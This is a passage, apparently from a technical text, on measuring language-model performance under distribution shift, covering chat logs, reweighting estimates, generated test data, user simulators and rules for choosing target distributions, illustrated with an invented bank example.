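Logs avoid the artificial choice of data sets because users decide what to write, but they represent only the users of one service. Zhao and colleagues warn that many WildChat users probably work in IT, since the chatbots were on Hugging Face. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and the lack of accounts may have attracted people who wanted to write things they wouldn't write under their own names. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5 percent of the users' messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.7 percent.

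In a sample of English conversations, 6.7 percent of opening prompts were about coding and 61.9 percent asked for help with writing, including fiction, even though programmers were expected to be overrepresented among the users. Knowing where the users came from was not enough to predict what they would ask.

A second log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. English accounts for 78 percent of its turns, compared with 53 percent in WildChat, and its average user message is less than a quarter as long. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring both logs, found a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Neither log represents real use in general. LMSYS-Chat-1M is also harder to divide by group because, according to *Priming, Path-dependence,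 and Plasticity* (2026), it records less about its users.

What people share publicly about chatbots also differs from what they type into them. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted WildChat conversations and chatbot screenshots from Twitter into the same categories of use and found different patterns across languages.

Larger logs aren't necessarily better. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, has enormous spikes in daily traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 hashed addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, and used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of the remaining traffic that didn't look like conversation. It also treats results about individual users with caution, because an office may share one address and one person may have several.

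None of these logs contains phone calls with bank customers. If those calls are the target distribution, a few hundred from the bank itself would be more useful than a million conversations from WildChat.

### LENS and the meaning of 73 percent

Seegmiller and Preum's experiment with WildChat prompts used a method called LENS. It starts from 479,000 English opening prompts with the answers that OpenAI's models gave, and divides them in three ways:

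- By time, they sorted the prompts into 12 equal groups, which they call months.
- By type of user, they formed eight groups according to when an address first appeared and how many prompts it sent per day.
- By place, they used five American states, Paris, Tokyo, Moscow and the Russian region of Krasnodar.

These divisions gave 27 training sets. Training three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each set produced 81 models, which were tested in 192 settings. In each setting, the model answered 100 prompts from a different month, user group or place. A second model with the same base, trained on data that included the target, answered the same prompts. GPT-4o then judged which answer was better.

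| What changed | Settings | Lost, % | Won, % | Tied, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| Type of user | 56 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Place | 72 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

The 73 percent figure is the average share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model could answer every prompt correctly and still lose most comparisons to a rival whose correct answers were slightly more detailed. LENS therefore resembles the target drop, which also compares a model with one trained on the target.

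Even without a shift, the figure would not be zero. Two equally good models with as many ties as in the first row would each lose about 41 percent of the time, so the 44 percent loss rate over time is only slightly above that baseline. The difference is small partly because the models' training periods overlapped. To test on month 5, for instance, one model trained on months 0 to 2 and its rival on months 0 to 5, so about half of the rival's prompts came from the same months as the first model's.

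Even the small loss over time might come from a change in the answers rather than the prompts. About 76 percent of the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and 24 percent from GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, and from January 2024 GPT-4 handled more conversations than GPT-3.5. A comparison model trained on later data therefore often learned from a larger share of GPT-4 answers. Seegmiller and Preum describe no control for this, though they could have restricted both training sets to answers from one model.

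Better training answers can't explain the results for users and places, though. The researchers tested every pair of groups in both directions. If Paris had better answers than Moscow, the model trained on Paris should have done relatively well on prompts from Moscow, but models trained on another group rarely beat the model trained on the group being tested.

Near-copies more plausibly explain part of these lopsided results. The rival trained on prompts from the same groups of users that supplied the test. The researchers removed exact duplicates but found that heavy users often reused a template with small changes. A rival trained on twenty versions of a template would have an advantage on the twenty-first. A company that trains on its own customers' prompts would get the same advantage, so the effect is real, but it is weaker evidence for the study's claim that the general ability to follow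 instructions fails to transfer.

A useful check would be to train two models on random halves of the same group and have them compete. If one still lost far more often, the cause would be something in the procedure rather than the shift.

### MAUVE, a measure of distance between sets of text

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how far apart the prompts were, mainly with MAUVE, which other researchers had developed to compare machine-written text with human text. It works in four steps:

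1. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar content get similar lists.
2. A program groups these lists into clusters and counts what share of each set falls into each cluster.
3. It mixes the two sets of shares in varying proportions, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measures how far P and Q each are from the mixture.
4. It plots these distances as a curve and takes the area under it. The result is close to 1 for two samples with the same distribution and close to 0 for two that hardly overlap.

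The distance in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖R) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / r_k),

where p_k and r_k are the shares in cluster k. Suppose half of the website's messages are about cards and half about transfers, while 90 percent of calls are about cards. An equal mixture has 70 percent about cards, and the divergences from it are 0.09 for the messages and 0.12 for the calls. If the two sources had the same shares, both would be 0.

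Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 on average. Pairs of user groups scored 0.61, pairs of periods 0.54 and pairs of places only 0.05. Some of the distance between places may be due to language, since the study prints a French prompt among its supposedly English examples from Paris.

By this measure, the user groups were slightly closer together than the periods, yet models lost twice as many comparisons when the user group changed. MAUVE therefore can't replace testing the model, at least when comparing different kinds of shift. It also compares only the inputs, so it can't detect a concept shift.

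### Estimating accuracy without target labels

The bank may have thousands of messages from its new mobile app but no labels for them. If it has labelled messages from its website, it can reweight them to resemble the app. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of message x on the website and in the app. Then

R_Q(f) = E_P[ (q(x) / p(x)) · L(f(x), y) ].

If one type of message is three times as common in the app as another, it counts three times as much.

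| | Share on website | Share in app | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long messages | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 5% |
| Short messages | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 25% |

The model's error rate on the website is 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 25 = 9 percent. For the app, the estimate is 0.3 · 5 + 0.7 · 25 = 19 percent, which the bank can calculate without labelling any messages from the app. But reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the bank has 1,000 labelled messages from the website, the 200 short ones carry 70 percent of the weight, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 390 equally weighted messages.

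Real messages don't come in two types, so the bank can't simply count them. It would usually train a classifier to tell website messages from app messages and calculate the weights from the classifier's probabilities. Many researchers also train a model g to predict the loss on each message, and combine the two:

R_Q(f) ≈ average of g(x) in the app + average of w(x) · (L − g(x)) on the website,

where w(x) is the weight. This estimate is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the weights or the predicted losses are correct.

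Both methods assume that only the inputs have shifted (covariate shift), so that Q(y|x) = P(y|x). Ulichney and Coston point out that nobody can test this directly without target labels. Both methods also assume overlap, meaning that every kind of message in the app also occurs on the website. Typed messages and call transcripts often fail this condition. If a classifier can always tell them apart, no weighting of the typed messages will make them resemble calls.

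Ulichney and Coston add another weight when past decisions determined which cases have labels. If staff labelled one in four messages of some type, each labelled message counts four times. This also assumes that labelled and unlabelled messages with the same text have the same answers. On hospital records, their method tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems, but they didn't test it on written messages.

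Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence or from how often several models agree, as Yu and colleagues describe. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods on 29 shifted data sets, many of which contain images.

### When the text omits something important

Reweighting can correct only for differences that the weights take into account. Suppose that new customers use the same short phrases as regular customers but often mean something else by them. The model gets 15 percent of regular customers' short messages wrong and 40 percent of new customers'. On the website, new customers write 40 percent of the short messages, which gives the error rate of 25 percent in the table. In the app, they write 80 percent, so the error rate on short messages is really 35 percent. The true overall error rate in the app is

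0.3 · 5 + 0.7 · 35 = 26 percent,

while the reweighted estimate is still 19 percent. If the app had fewer new customers than the website, the estimate would be too pessimistic instead.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* found an optimistic error of this kind when estimating GPT-4.1's performance on altered maths problems. The reference was MATH, a set of competition problems. One target changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning required. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so for the second. Most of the smaller models used to compute the weights barely distinguished the original problems from those that required new reasoning, so the weights they produced were nearly equal.

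Memorisation may be another omitted variable. The researchers expected GPT-4.1's training data to include MATH but not the altered problems. The weighting model could therefore rate two problems as equally difficult even though GPT-4.1 had memorised the answer to only one.

The study proposes adding a margin for omitted variables:

worst-case loss = adjusted loss + S · σ · ν.

Here σ measures how badly the available information predicts the loss, and ν grows as the weights become more unequal. The data determine both, but the user has to choose S, which represents how strongly the omitted variables affect the loss and the weights. One way to choose S is to hide some known variables, measure how much the estimate changes, and assume that the unknown ones matter about as much. With a large enough S, the worst case reached GPT-4.1's true loss, but the researchers could tell which value was large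 enough only because they had the correct answers for the altered problems.

The bank could get similar information by labelling a modest number of messages. If it labelled 200 randomly chosen messages from the app and found an error rate of 26 percent, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the result would cast serious doubt on the estimate of 19 percent.

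## Generating examples with rules, language models and simulated users

Labelling enough real messages for every combination of domain, style and period would take a bank years. Generated examples cost far less, and the bank can produce them even for kinds of customers it doesn't have yet. But a generated test represents the generator's distribution, which may differ from the target distribution.

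### Four ways to generate an example

A fixed rule, such as one that swaps letters, changes only what the programmer specified. It takes almost no compute to run, but it can't reorganise a message the way a caller would.

A language model has more freedom when the tester asks it to rewrite a whole message, for example in a casual style. The tester tells it to keep the content and then has to check whether it did. The tester can still pair each rewritten message with its original for comparison.

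A language model can also write a new message from a description, such as "a customer phones about a failed top-up". The description supplies the label, but there is no original message to compare the new one with.

A user simulator has the most freedom, because it plays the user through a whole conversation. The tester gives it a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and it responds to whatever the assistant writes. The tester can therefore check whether an assistant asks the right questions, but two assistants tested on the same goal receive different messages.

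| Method | What stays constant | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Content and most of the wording | Some programming |
| Rewriting by a language model | The content, if the model follows instructions | Checking that each answer is still right |
| Writing from a description | Only what the description specifies | Checking labels, and collecting real text for comparison |
| User simulator | The user's goal and the task | Many model calls per conversation, and people to compare with |

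### Validity, fidelity and coverage

Generated data can go wrong in three ways, and each needs its own test. The stated answer may no longer be right (validity), the text may not resemble text from the target distribution Q (fidelity), and the set may miss some of the variety in Q, including rare cases (coverage).

A thousand copies of one real, correctly labelled phone call would pass the tests of validity and fidelity but fail on coverage. Shuffling the labels on a thousand different calls would make them fail on validity, though they would still pass the other two tests.

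Suppose a customer writes, "My transfer of 200 pounds to Anna on Monday hasn't arrived," and the label is "transfer not received". A language model might rewrite this as casual speech:

"Hi there! So, um, I sent, you know, 200 pounds to Anna on Monday, and, well, it still hasn't arrived. Could you please look into that for me? Thanks so much!"

The rewritten request passes the validity test because it keeps the same amount, recipient, day and problem. It has fillers, but its sentences are complete and it gives every detail at once. A real caller might instead begin, "yeah hi, it's, I sent my friend some money and she's not, it's not there", and give the amount and the day only when asked.

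One odd example is weak evidence, so the bank should compare many rewritten requests with real ones. If 90 percent of the rewritten requests state an amount but only 25 percent of real callers do so in their first sentence, the rewritten set fails on fidelity, even if all its labels are correct.

Invalid examples can greatly change a result. In the HIVE experiment, compressed speech lowered accuracy by 24.1 percent overall but by 14.9 percent on questions judged to keep their meaning. Discarding invalid examples can help, but it can also reduce coverage, because a checker is most likely to reject garbled messages and some real callers are hard to follow too.

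### How closely generated text matches human text

Two recent studies tested fidelity with a method from the linguist Douglas Biber. In 1988 he counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in many kinds of text and grouped those that tended to occur together into six dimensions. One dimension runs from involved language, as in conversation, to informational language, as in a report.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts, had them write the rest, and compared each continuation with the human author's. Most models' English continuations were more informational than the human ones and used more explicit reference, which identifies things in the text itself instead of relying on words like "here" and "later".

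Human authors change style within a text too, so the researchers compared each model's shift with the ordinary variation between the two halves of a human text. The base version of Llama 3.1, which had no training to follow instructions, matched the style of the human second halves about as closely as the first halves did. Instruction-tuned models often did worse. Changing the randomness of the output had no systematic effect on style, so a tester can't expect to fix the problem that way.

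The models were much worse in Czech. The best model's overall shift there was about 40, which hardly any model exceeded in English. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the Czech one combines eight dimensions and the English one six. Still, some models couldn't produce usable Czech.

Five hundred words of human text help a lot, but a tester who wants new examples may have only a description. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested this harder case with seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts described the situation, such as who was speaking and about what, and the models wrote in five registers: conversation, academic papers, instructions, stories and news.

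To compare 600 generated texts with 600 human ones, the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score that is 1 for two texts with identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = (average similarity among human texts) + (average similarity among generated texts) − 2 · (average similarity between a human and a generated text).

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.20.

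Two samples of human text rarely differed by more than 0.0025, but every model's text differed from human text by more than this in every register. This difference was far larger for conversation than for instructions. In conversation, the models' texts were less involved than human speech and used longer words. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually brought the models' text only slightly closer to human text. Larger models weren't reliably closer, and the closest model differed between registers.

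Nieth and colleagues also measured how much the texts varied. In four registers, the models' texts generally varied less than people's, which suggests poor coverage. In conversation they varied more, but this doesn't show good coverage, because they may have varied in ways that people's texts don't. The texts were about 400 tokens long, so the results may not hold for a one-sentence request to a bank.

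### DialectLLM

Giving the language model more guidance can improve both validity and fidelity. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), linguists who were native speakers helped generate conversations in nine national varieties of English. They rated how common each difference in vocabulary, spelling and grammar was, and these ratings determined how often the corresponding rule was available. For example, the British linguist rated "ring" instead of "call" 3 out of 4, so the program selected that rule for 60 percent of conversations. Language models then applied the selected rules to conversations in American English.

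The work found that earlier guidelines could produce invalid examples. One guideline illustrated a rule about verb tenses by changing "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum." A language model that followed this example learned to delete expressions of time, and changed "It rained on Monday" to "It has rained." Such a deletion could change the correct answer to a customer's question that depends on the day of a payment.

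Other mistakes affected only fidelity. For example, one model replaced "eggplant" with "aubergine" for Australian speakers, which kept the meaning but got the dialect wrong, because Australians say "eggplant".

Native speakers of six varieties preferred DialectLLM's text to that of an earlier system, Trans-EnV, in about 99 percent of comparisons. They often found Trans-EnV's grammar awkward or wrong, so their preference shows that DialectLLM improves on a weak system but doesn't show that its text is realistic.

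To check the generated conversations against naturally occurring English, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them and asked it to identify the dialect of passages from the International Corpus of English. Its accuracy on six varieties rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent, with nine answers to choose from. The generated text must therefore contain some cues that real speakers and writers also use.

But the check is indirect and doesn't establish that the cues are as frequent in real text, and the researchers had removed passages without markers of dialect. Training also raised accuracy on short generated conversations from about 30 to about 90 percent, far above the result on real passages. Dialect markers may be more consistent in generated text than in real text, though the real passages also differed in other ways.

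Coverage is limited too, because, as in other paired tests, all nine versions of a conversation keep the content of the American original.

### Simulated customers and paid participants

In a conversation, fidelity also depends on when the user gives information and how they react to mistakes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that can look up and change customers' records for an airline and a shop. Every simulator and three groups of people attempted the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

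The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of messages | People, % | GPT-4o, % |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contains "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Proposes a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and an order number. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number and later thanked the agent. It finished in three turns, and the person took eight.

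The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but less often with the four simulators specially trained to imitate users or people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these simulators' difficulty in following the task instructions. One of them, UserLM-8b, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

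Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent among people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent among people. Its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

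The human comparison has weaknesses too. The participants were paid to play customers, and someone whose air purifier had really broken might be more impatient. GPT-5 also screened their conversations for quality, which may have removed some realistic but untidy behaviour. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

Validity is also uncertain. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends in the expected state, but people judged 70.6 percent of the recorded failures to be successes. In some cases they may have missed errors in the database, and in others the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the answer key didn't include.

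### How a helpful simulator inflates the score

An agent has to obtain the necessary details before it can complete a request. If a simulated user provides them all in its first message, the test doesn't measure whether the agent can obtain them.

Suppose a task requires two details that real customers leave out. Assistant A completes 80 percent of requests once it has both, and it obtains each missing detail 90 percent of the time. Assistant B completes only 76 percent but obtains each detail 98 percent of the time. If these steps are independent, the success rates are

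A with real customers: 0.80 · 0.90² = 65 percent

B with real customers: 0.76 · 0.98² = 73 percent.

With a simulator that gives both details immediately, A scores 80 percent and B scores 76 percent. Both scores are too high, and they rank A above B even though B is better.

The agent's score depends on more than how much information the simulated user gives. UserLM-8b included almost twice as many names, numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did, but the agent did worse with it than with people. If a simulator loses track of its goal, the agent can fail no matter how much information the simulator gives.

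The choice of simulator can affect results as much as a real difference between agents. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, also describes evidence from τ-bench's retail tasks that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others.

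### Twenty-four simulators and real users

Zhou's group asked people to play customers. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) instead used WildChat conversations, in which people had their own reasons for using a chatbot. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. They then gave these goals to each of 24 simulators, which all talked to the same assistant.

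A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. A program sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters. As in MAUVE, the researchers then compared the shares of real and simulated conversations that fell in each cluster. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of each distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from an equal mixture of the two.

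The divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. The lowest divergence for any simulator was 0.246 in coding and 0.411 in writing. The writing result came from UserLM-8b, whose training data overlapped with the test conversations. The next lowest in writing was 0.466, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers also measured coverage and fidelity separately. Let P̂ and Q̂ be the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster. KL(P̂‖Q̂) is high when the simulator misses common human behaviour (poor coverage), and KL(Q̂‖P̂) is high when it often does things people rarely do (poor fidelity). The two values were similar for most simulators, so most had both problems. In coding conversations, Gemini reproduced users' requests for alternatives and rejections of proposed solutions, but it missed their terse, businesslike messages and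 added too many greetings and thanks.

People could recognise the clusters. When 15 people were shown three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, they picked the odd one out 86.7 percent of the time. Some of the gap between real and simulated users may come from the assistants they talked to. The real users had talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulators talked to the much newer Qwen3.5. A user who gets better answers has less to correct, so even a perfect simulator might have behaved differently from the original users.

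A simulator that closely imitates people in one setting also may not do so in another. Humanlm-opinion nearly matched the best simulator on coding, with a divergence of 0.247. In the customer service study, however, it scored only 46.9 on the index of similarity to people, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

### When language models set the test

One objection to these methods is that they use language models to write tests for other language models. A generator may produce wording that similar models handle easily, and a model that also grades the answers may favor the same habits. Both effects could raise scores without making the assistant better for people.

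In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant in conversations with a language model that played the user. When they tested it with the same simulator, its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study of writing tasks, people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

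Another assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real WildChat messages. People preferred that assistant to the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time, so real data helped. Testing the first assistant with the WildChat simulator, instead of the one it had trained with, gave only a partial warning, because its score still rose from 60.9 to 72.9. This gain may have remained because the same language models graded the conversations in training and in the test.

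One remedy is for people to check a random sample of the generated examples, which works well for validity. If they find no wrong labels among 200, the share of all generated examples with wrong labels is probably below about 1.5 percent. People who know the target can also judge fidelity, but they can't tell which real examples are missing by reading generated ones.

Comparing generated examples with a small set of real ones can reveal missing cases and correct a score. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 78 percent of 2,000 simulated conversations. On 100 further tasks, it succeeds 78 times with the simulator and 64 times with people. Subtracting this 14-point difference from the original 78 percent gives a corrected estimate of 64 percent.

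But the correction may add little to the human results. If 22 of the 100 tasks succeeded only with the simulator and 8 only with people, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5.4 points. The human results alone give the same 64 percent with a standard error of 4.8 points. If the numbers were 15 and 1, the standard error of the corrected estimate would fall to about 3.9 points. Simulation therefore saves human effort only when the assistant fails on mostly the same tasks with the simulator as with people. The bank also can't assume that the same correction applies to another assistant. In the example with A and B, the simulator adds 15 points to A's score but only 3 to B's.

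Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and document writing. The human check should include every assistant that the bank is seriously considering, because a simulator might favour one of them. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three existing sets of checks failed to detect that a simulator had been altered to give a chosen agent better feedback, even though the alteration changed the agents' ranks.

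The bank can also combine simulators, which helps when they make different mistakes. Mehri and colleagues picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation and again measured the divergence from real users.

| Simulator | Coding, divergence | Writing, divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
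| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

Simulated users from Gemini and GPT-5.4 combined were closer to real users than those from either model alone. Adding Haiku to Gemma gave a worse match than Gemma alone, because the two behave similarly and Haiku is further from real users. In coding, even the combination of Gemini and GPT-5.4 diverges from real users about eight times as much as two sets of real users diverge from each other. Combining two simulators won't produce two-word replies if neither ever sends them.

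## Rules for deciding which target distribution matters

Suppose the bank has scored two models separately on each kind of request its customers send. It still has to decide which scores to base its choice on. Here is an invented example with three groups of requests.

| Group (invented) | Share of requests, % | Model C, % correct | Model D, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 70 | 95 | 91 |
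| Calls in standard English | 25 | 90 | 90 |
| Calls in a dialect | 5 | 60 | 85 |

Suppose a bank is choosing between two language models, C and D. C is better at typed messages, and D is better at calls in a dialect. The bank could compare their performance on the mixture of requests it expects, on the group that each model serves worst, or on the expected mixture with errors weighted by the harm they do. It could also use a diagnostic target, which is a set of inputs that a tester picks to expose one weakness.

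### The expected mixture

Under this rule, each group counts in proportion to its share of requests:

C: 0.70 · 95 + 0.25 · 90 + 0.05 · 60 = 92.0 percent

D: 0.70 · 91 + 0.25 · 90 + 0.05 · 85 = 90.45 percent.

C is preferable because it sends about 155 more requests in every 10,000 to the right desk. The rule works best when an error does about the same harm whoever it affects and the bank has good records of what its customers send.

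Its main weakness is that a small group hardly affects the average. In the earlier example of dialect speakers, C's average would rise by only 1.75 points if it handled dialect calls as well as typed messages.

Applying the rule also requires forecasting future requests. If dialect calls rose from 5 to about 10.3 percent of requests, and typed messages fell by the same amount, the two averages would be equal. This could happen even with the same customers, because callers who gave up on the bank's old system might come back once a new one recognized their speech. What people ask also changes over time.

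A bank that is unsure of the future mixture can average over several forecasts. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, describe aiming for good performance on a "typical" target when one can estimate how likely each target is. Suppose the bank thinks dialect calls are equally likely to stay at 5 percent or rise to 20 percent, again replacing typed messages. The expected share of dialect calls is then 12.5 percent, and D leads by 90.0 to 89.4.

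### The worst-served group

D beats C by 85 to 60 when each is judged by its worst group. This rule suits a service that everyone must be able to use, such as reporting a stolen card. It also suits cases where an opponent picks the inputs, which is why Kostin and colleagues connect worst-case measures with security. A fraudster would send whichever kind of request the model handles worst, even if honest customers rarely send it.

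But under this rule, only accuracy on the worst group counts. A model that scored 86 percent on all three groups would rank above D, even though it would be less accurate on 95 percent of requests.

The winner also depends on which groups the bank lists. If it listed callers who stutter as a separate group, and C scored 70 percent on their calls and D scored 50, C would win by 60 to 50.

A longer list of groups also makes the lowest score less reliable. If a model's true accuracy were 85 percent on each of ten groups and the bank tested 50 requests from each, the lowest of the ten measured scores would average about 77 percent.

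### Errors weighted by harm

Let w_g be a group's share of requests, R_g the model's error rate on them, and c_g the cost of an error. The expected cost per request is

Σ_g w_g c_g R_g.

Suppose an error on a dialect call costs five times as much as any other error, perhaps because many of these callers have no other way to reach the bank. Then

C: 0.70 · 0.05 + 0.25 · 0.10 + 0.05 · 5 · 0.40 = 0.160

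D: 0.70 · 0.09 + 0.25 · 0.10 + 0.05 · 5 · 0.15 = 0.126.

Weighting by harm is the best of these rules when some errors are much more serious than others and the bank can estimate by how much. However, the estimates are hard to check and can decide the result, so the bank should also calculate where the ranking changes. D has the lower weighted error whenever an error on a dialect call counts more than 2.24 times as much as another error. D therefore wins whether the right figure is four or six, and the bank doesn't have to settle which.

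Counting each of a group's errors five times produces the same ranking as testing on a mixture with more requests from that group. Here the mixture would be about 58 percent typed messages, 21 percent calls in standard English and 21 percent calls in a dialect. Weighting errors only by group is therefore equivalent to choosing a different target distribution.

The harm from a mistake can also depend on the kind of mistake, which changes the loss but not the target distribution. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a video filter for children with a system for detecting shoplifters. It is better for the filter to block some harmless videos than to show a harmful one, while a shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves.

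### Diagnostic targets

Diagnostic targets are best for finding out why a model fails, because they separate one possible cause from the others. To find out why C does badly on dialect calls, the bank could collect only calls in which the customer uses a dialect word for a card or a payment. If C failed on these and did well on other dialect calls, a list of local words might fix most of the errors.

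The score on such a test doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in use. If C got 70 percent of these calls wrong and they made up 1 percent of all requests, they would account for only 0.7 percentage points of its overall error rate.

A diagnostic score can also improve while the model gets worse. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) defines specification overfitting as improving a chosen measure at the expense of the main task or other requirements. The models that Gokhale and colleagues trained on filtered data fit this description, since they did better on HANS but worse on altered inputs. Roth and colleagues examined 74 papers that measured some requirement, such as robustness or fairness, besides performance on the main task. In 62, the researchers tried to improve the extra measure, but only 48 papers studied how this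 affected other measures, and 59 gave no advice on how to use the results. A bank that asks for better scores on dialect words should therefore keep testing the model on its ordinary mixture of requests.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

The worst-group rule compares finished models. Distributionally robust optimisation applies a similar idea during training. The developer names a set S of possible target distributions and looks for the model whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest:

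min over f of [ max over Q in S of E_Q[ L(f(x), y) ] ].

If the real target is in S, the model's expected loss on it can't exceed this maximum.

The bank can calculate the same maximum for C and D. If it allows every mixture in which no group's share exceeds m times its present share, the worst mixture has as many dialect calls as the limit permits, followed by calls in standard English.

| Largest growth in any share (m) | C, worst error rate, % | D, worst error rate, % |
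|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 8.0 | 9.55 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 10.65 |

C has the lower worst-case error if m is below about 1.6, and D does if m is higher. The bank can't determine which m to use from the mathematics.

Dropping the groups and allowing any sufficiently large selection of requests is too pessimistic, as *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) explains. In the bank's case, the worst half of all requests would contain every request the model gets wrong. C's error rate on its worst half is 16 percent and D's is 19.1 percent, exactly double their averages, so the ranking is the same as before. On the worst 5 percent of requests, both models get everything wrong. Neither result gives the bank any information about its customers.

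Training a language model to do well on every small selection of sentences can be harmful. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented collection of six sentences, one of which is ungrammatical and extremely rare. A model's loss is high on any sentence to which it assigns a low probability, so this kind of training forces it to give the ungrammatical sentence as much probability as the valid ones. Garbled transcripts and wrongly labelled messages in a bank's records could have a similar effect.

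Oren and colleagues therefore allowed only the mixture of topics to change. A program sorted the training sentences into topics by their words, and the training method gave more weight to the topics on which the model was doing worst. Some topics are harder to predict than others however good the model is, so with the usual loss, training concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. The researchers corrected this by subtracting the loss of a simple model fitted to each topic, so that a topic gained weight only if the main model could do better on it.

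They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews, while one trained on 10 percent reviews and 90 percent news had a perplexity of 43. The new method closed half of this gap, lowering perplexity by 5.5 points, without using any information about the target. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

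The set still reflects someone's choice of groups. A program that sorts requests by topic would group a typed message with a phone call about the same failed payment, so the method wouldn't protect callers as a group. Kostin and colleagues note that most work on distributional robustness assumes the set is known and concentrates on minimising the loss over it.

### Robust satisficing

A bank may find it easier to decide how many errors it can accept than to list the distributions it might face. Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from an acceptable loss τ on the reference distribution P. It then looks for the model with the smallest number k such that, for every distribution Q,

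E_Q[ L(f(x), y) ] ≤ τ + k · d(P, Q),

where d is a distance between distributions. The number k is the model's fragility, or how fast its loss can rise above τ as the inputs move away from the reference.

To apply this to the invented example, take the bank's present mixture as P, and let d be the share of requests that would have to move from one group to another to turn P into Q. Suppose the bank accepts an error rate of 10 percent. For both models, the limit on k comes from the mixture in which dialect calls replace all typed messages, so that d = 0.7:

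C: k = (0.325 − 0.10) / 0.7 = 0.32

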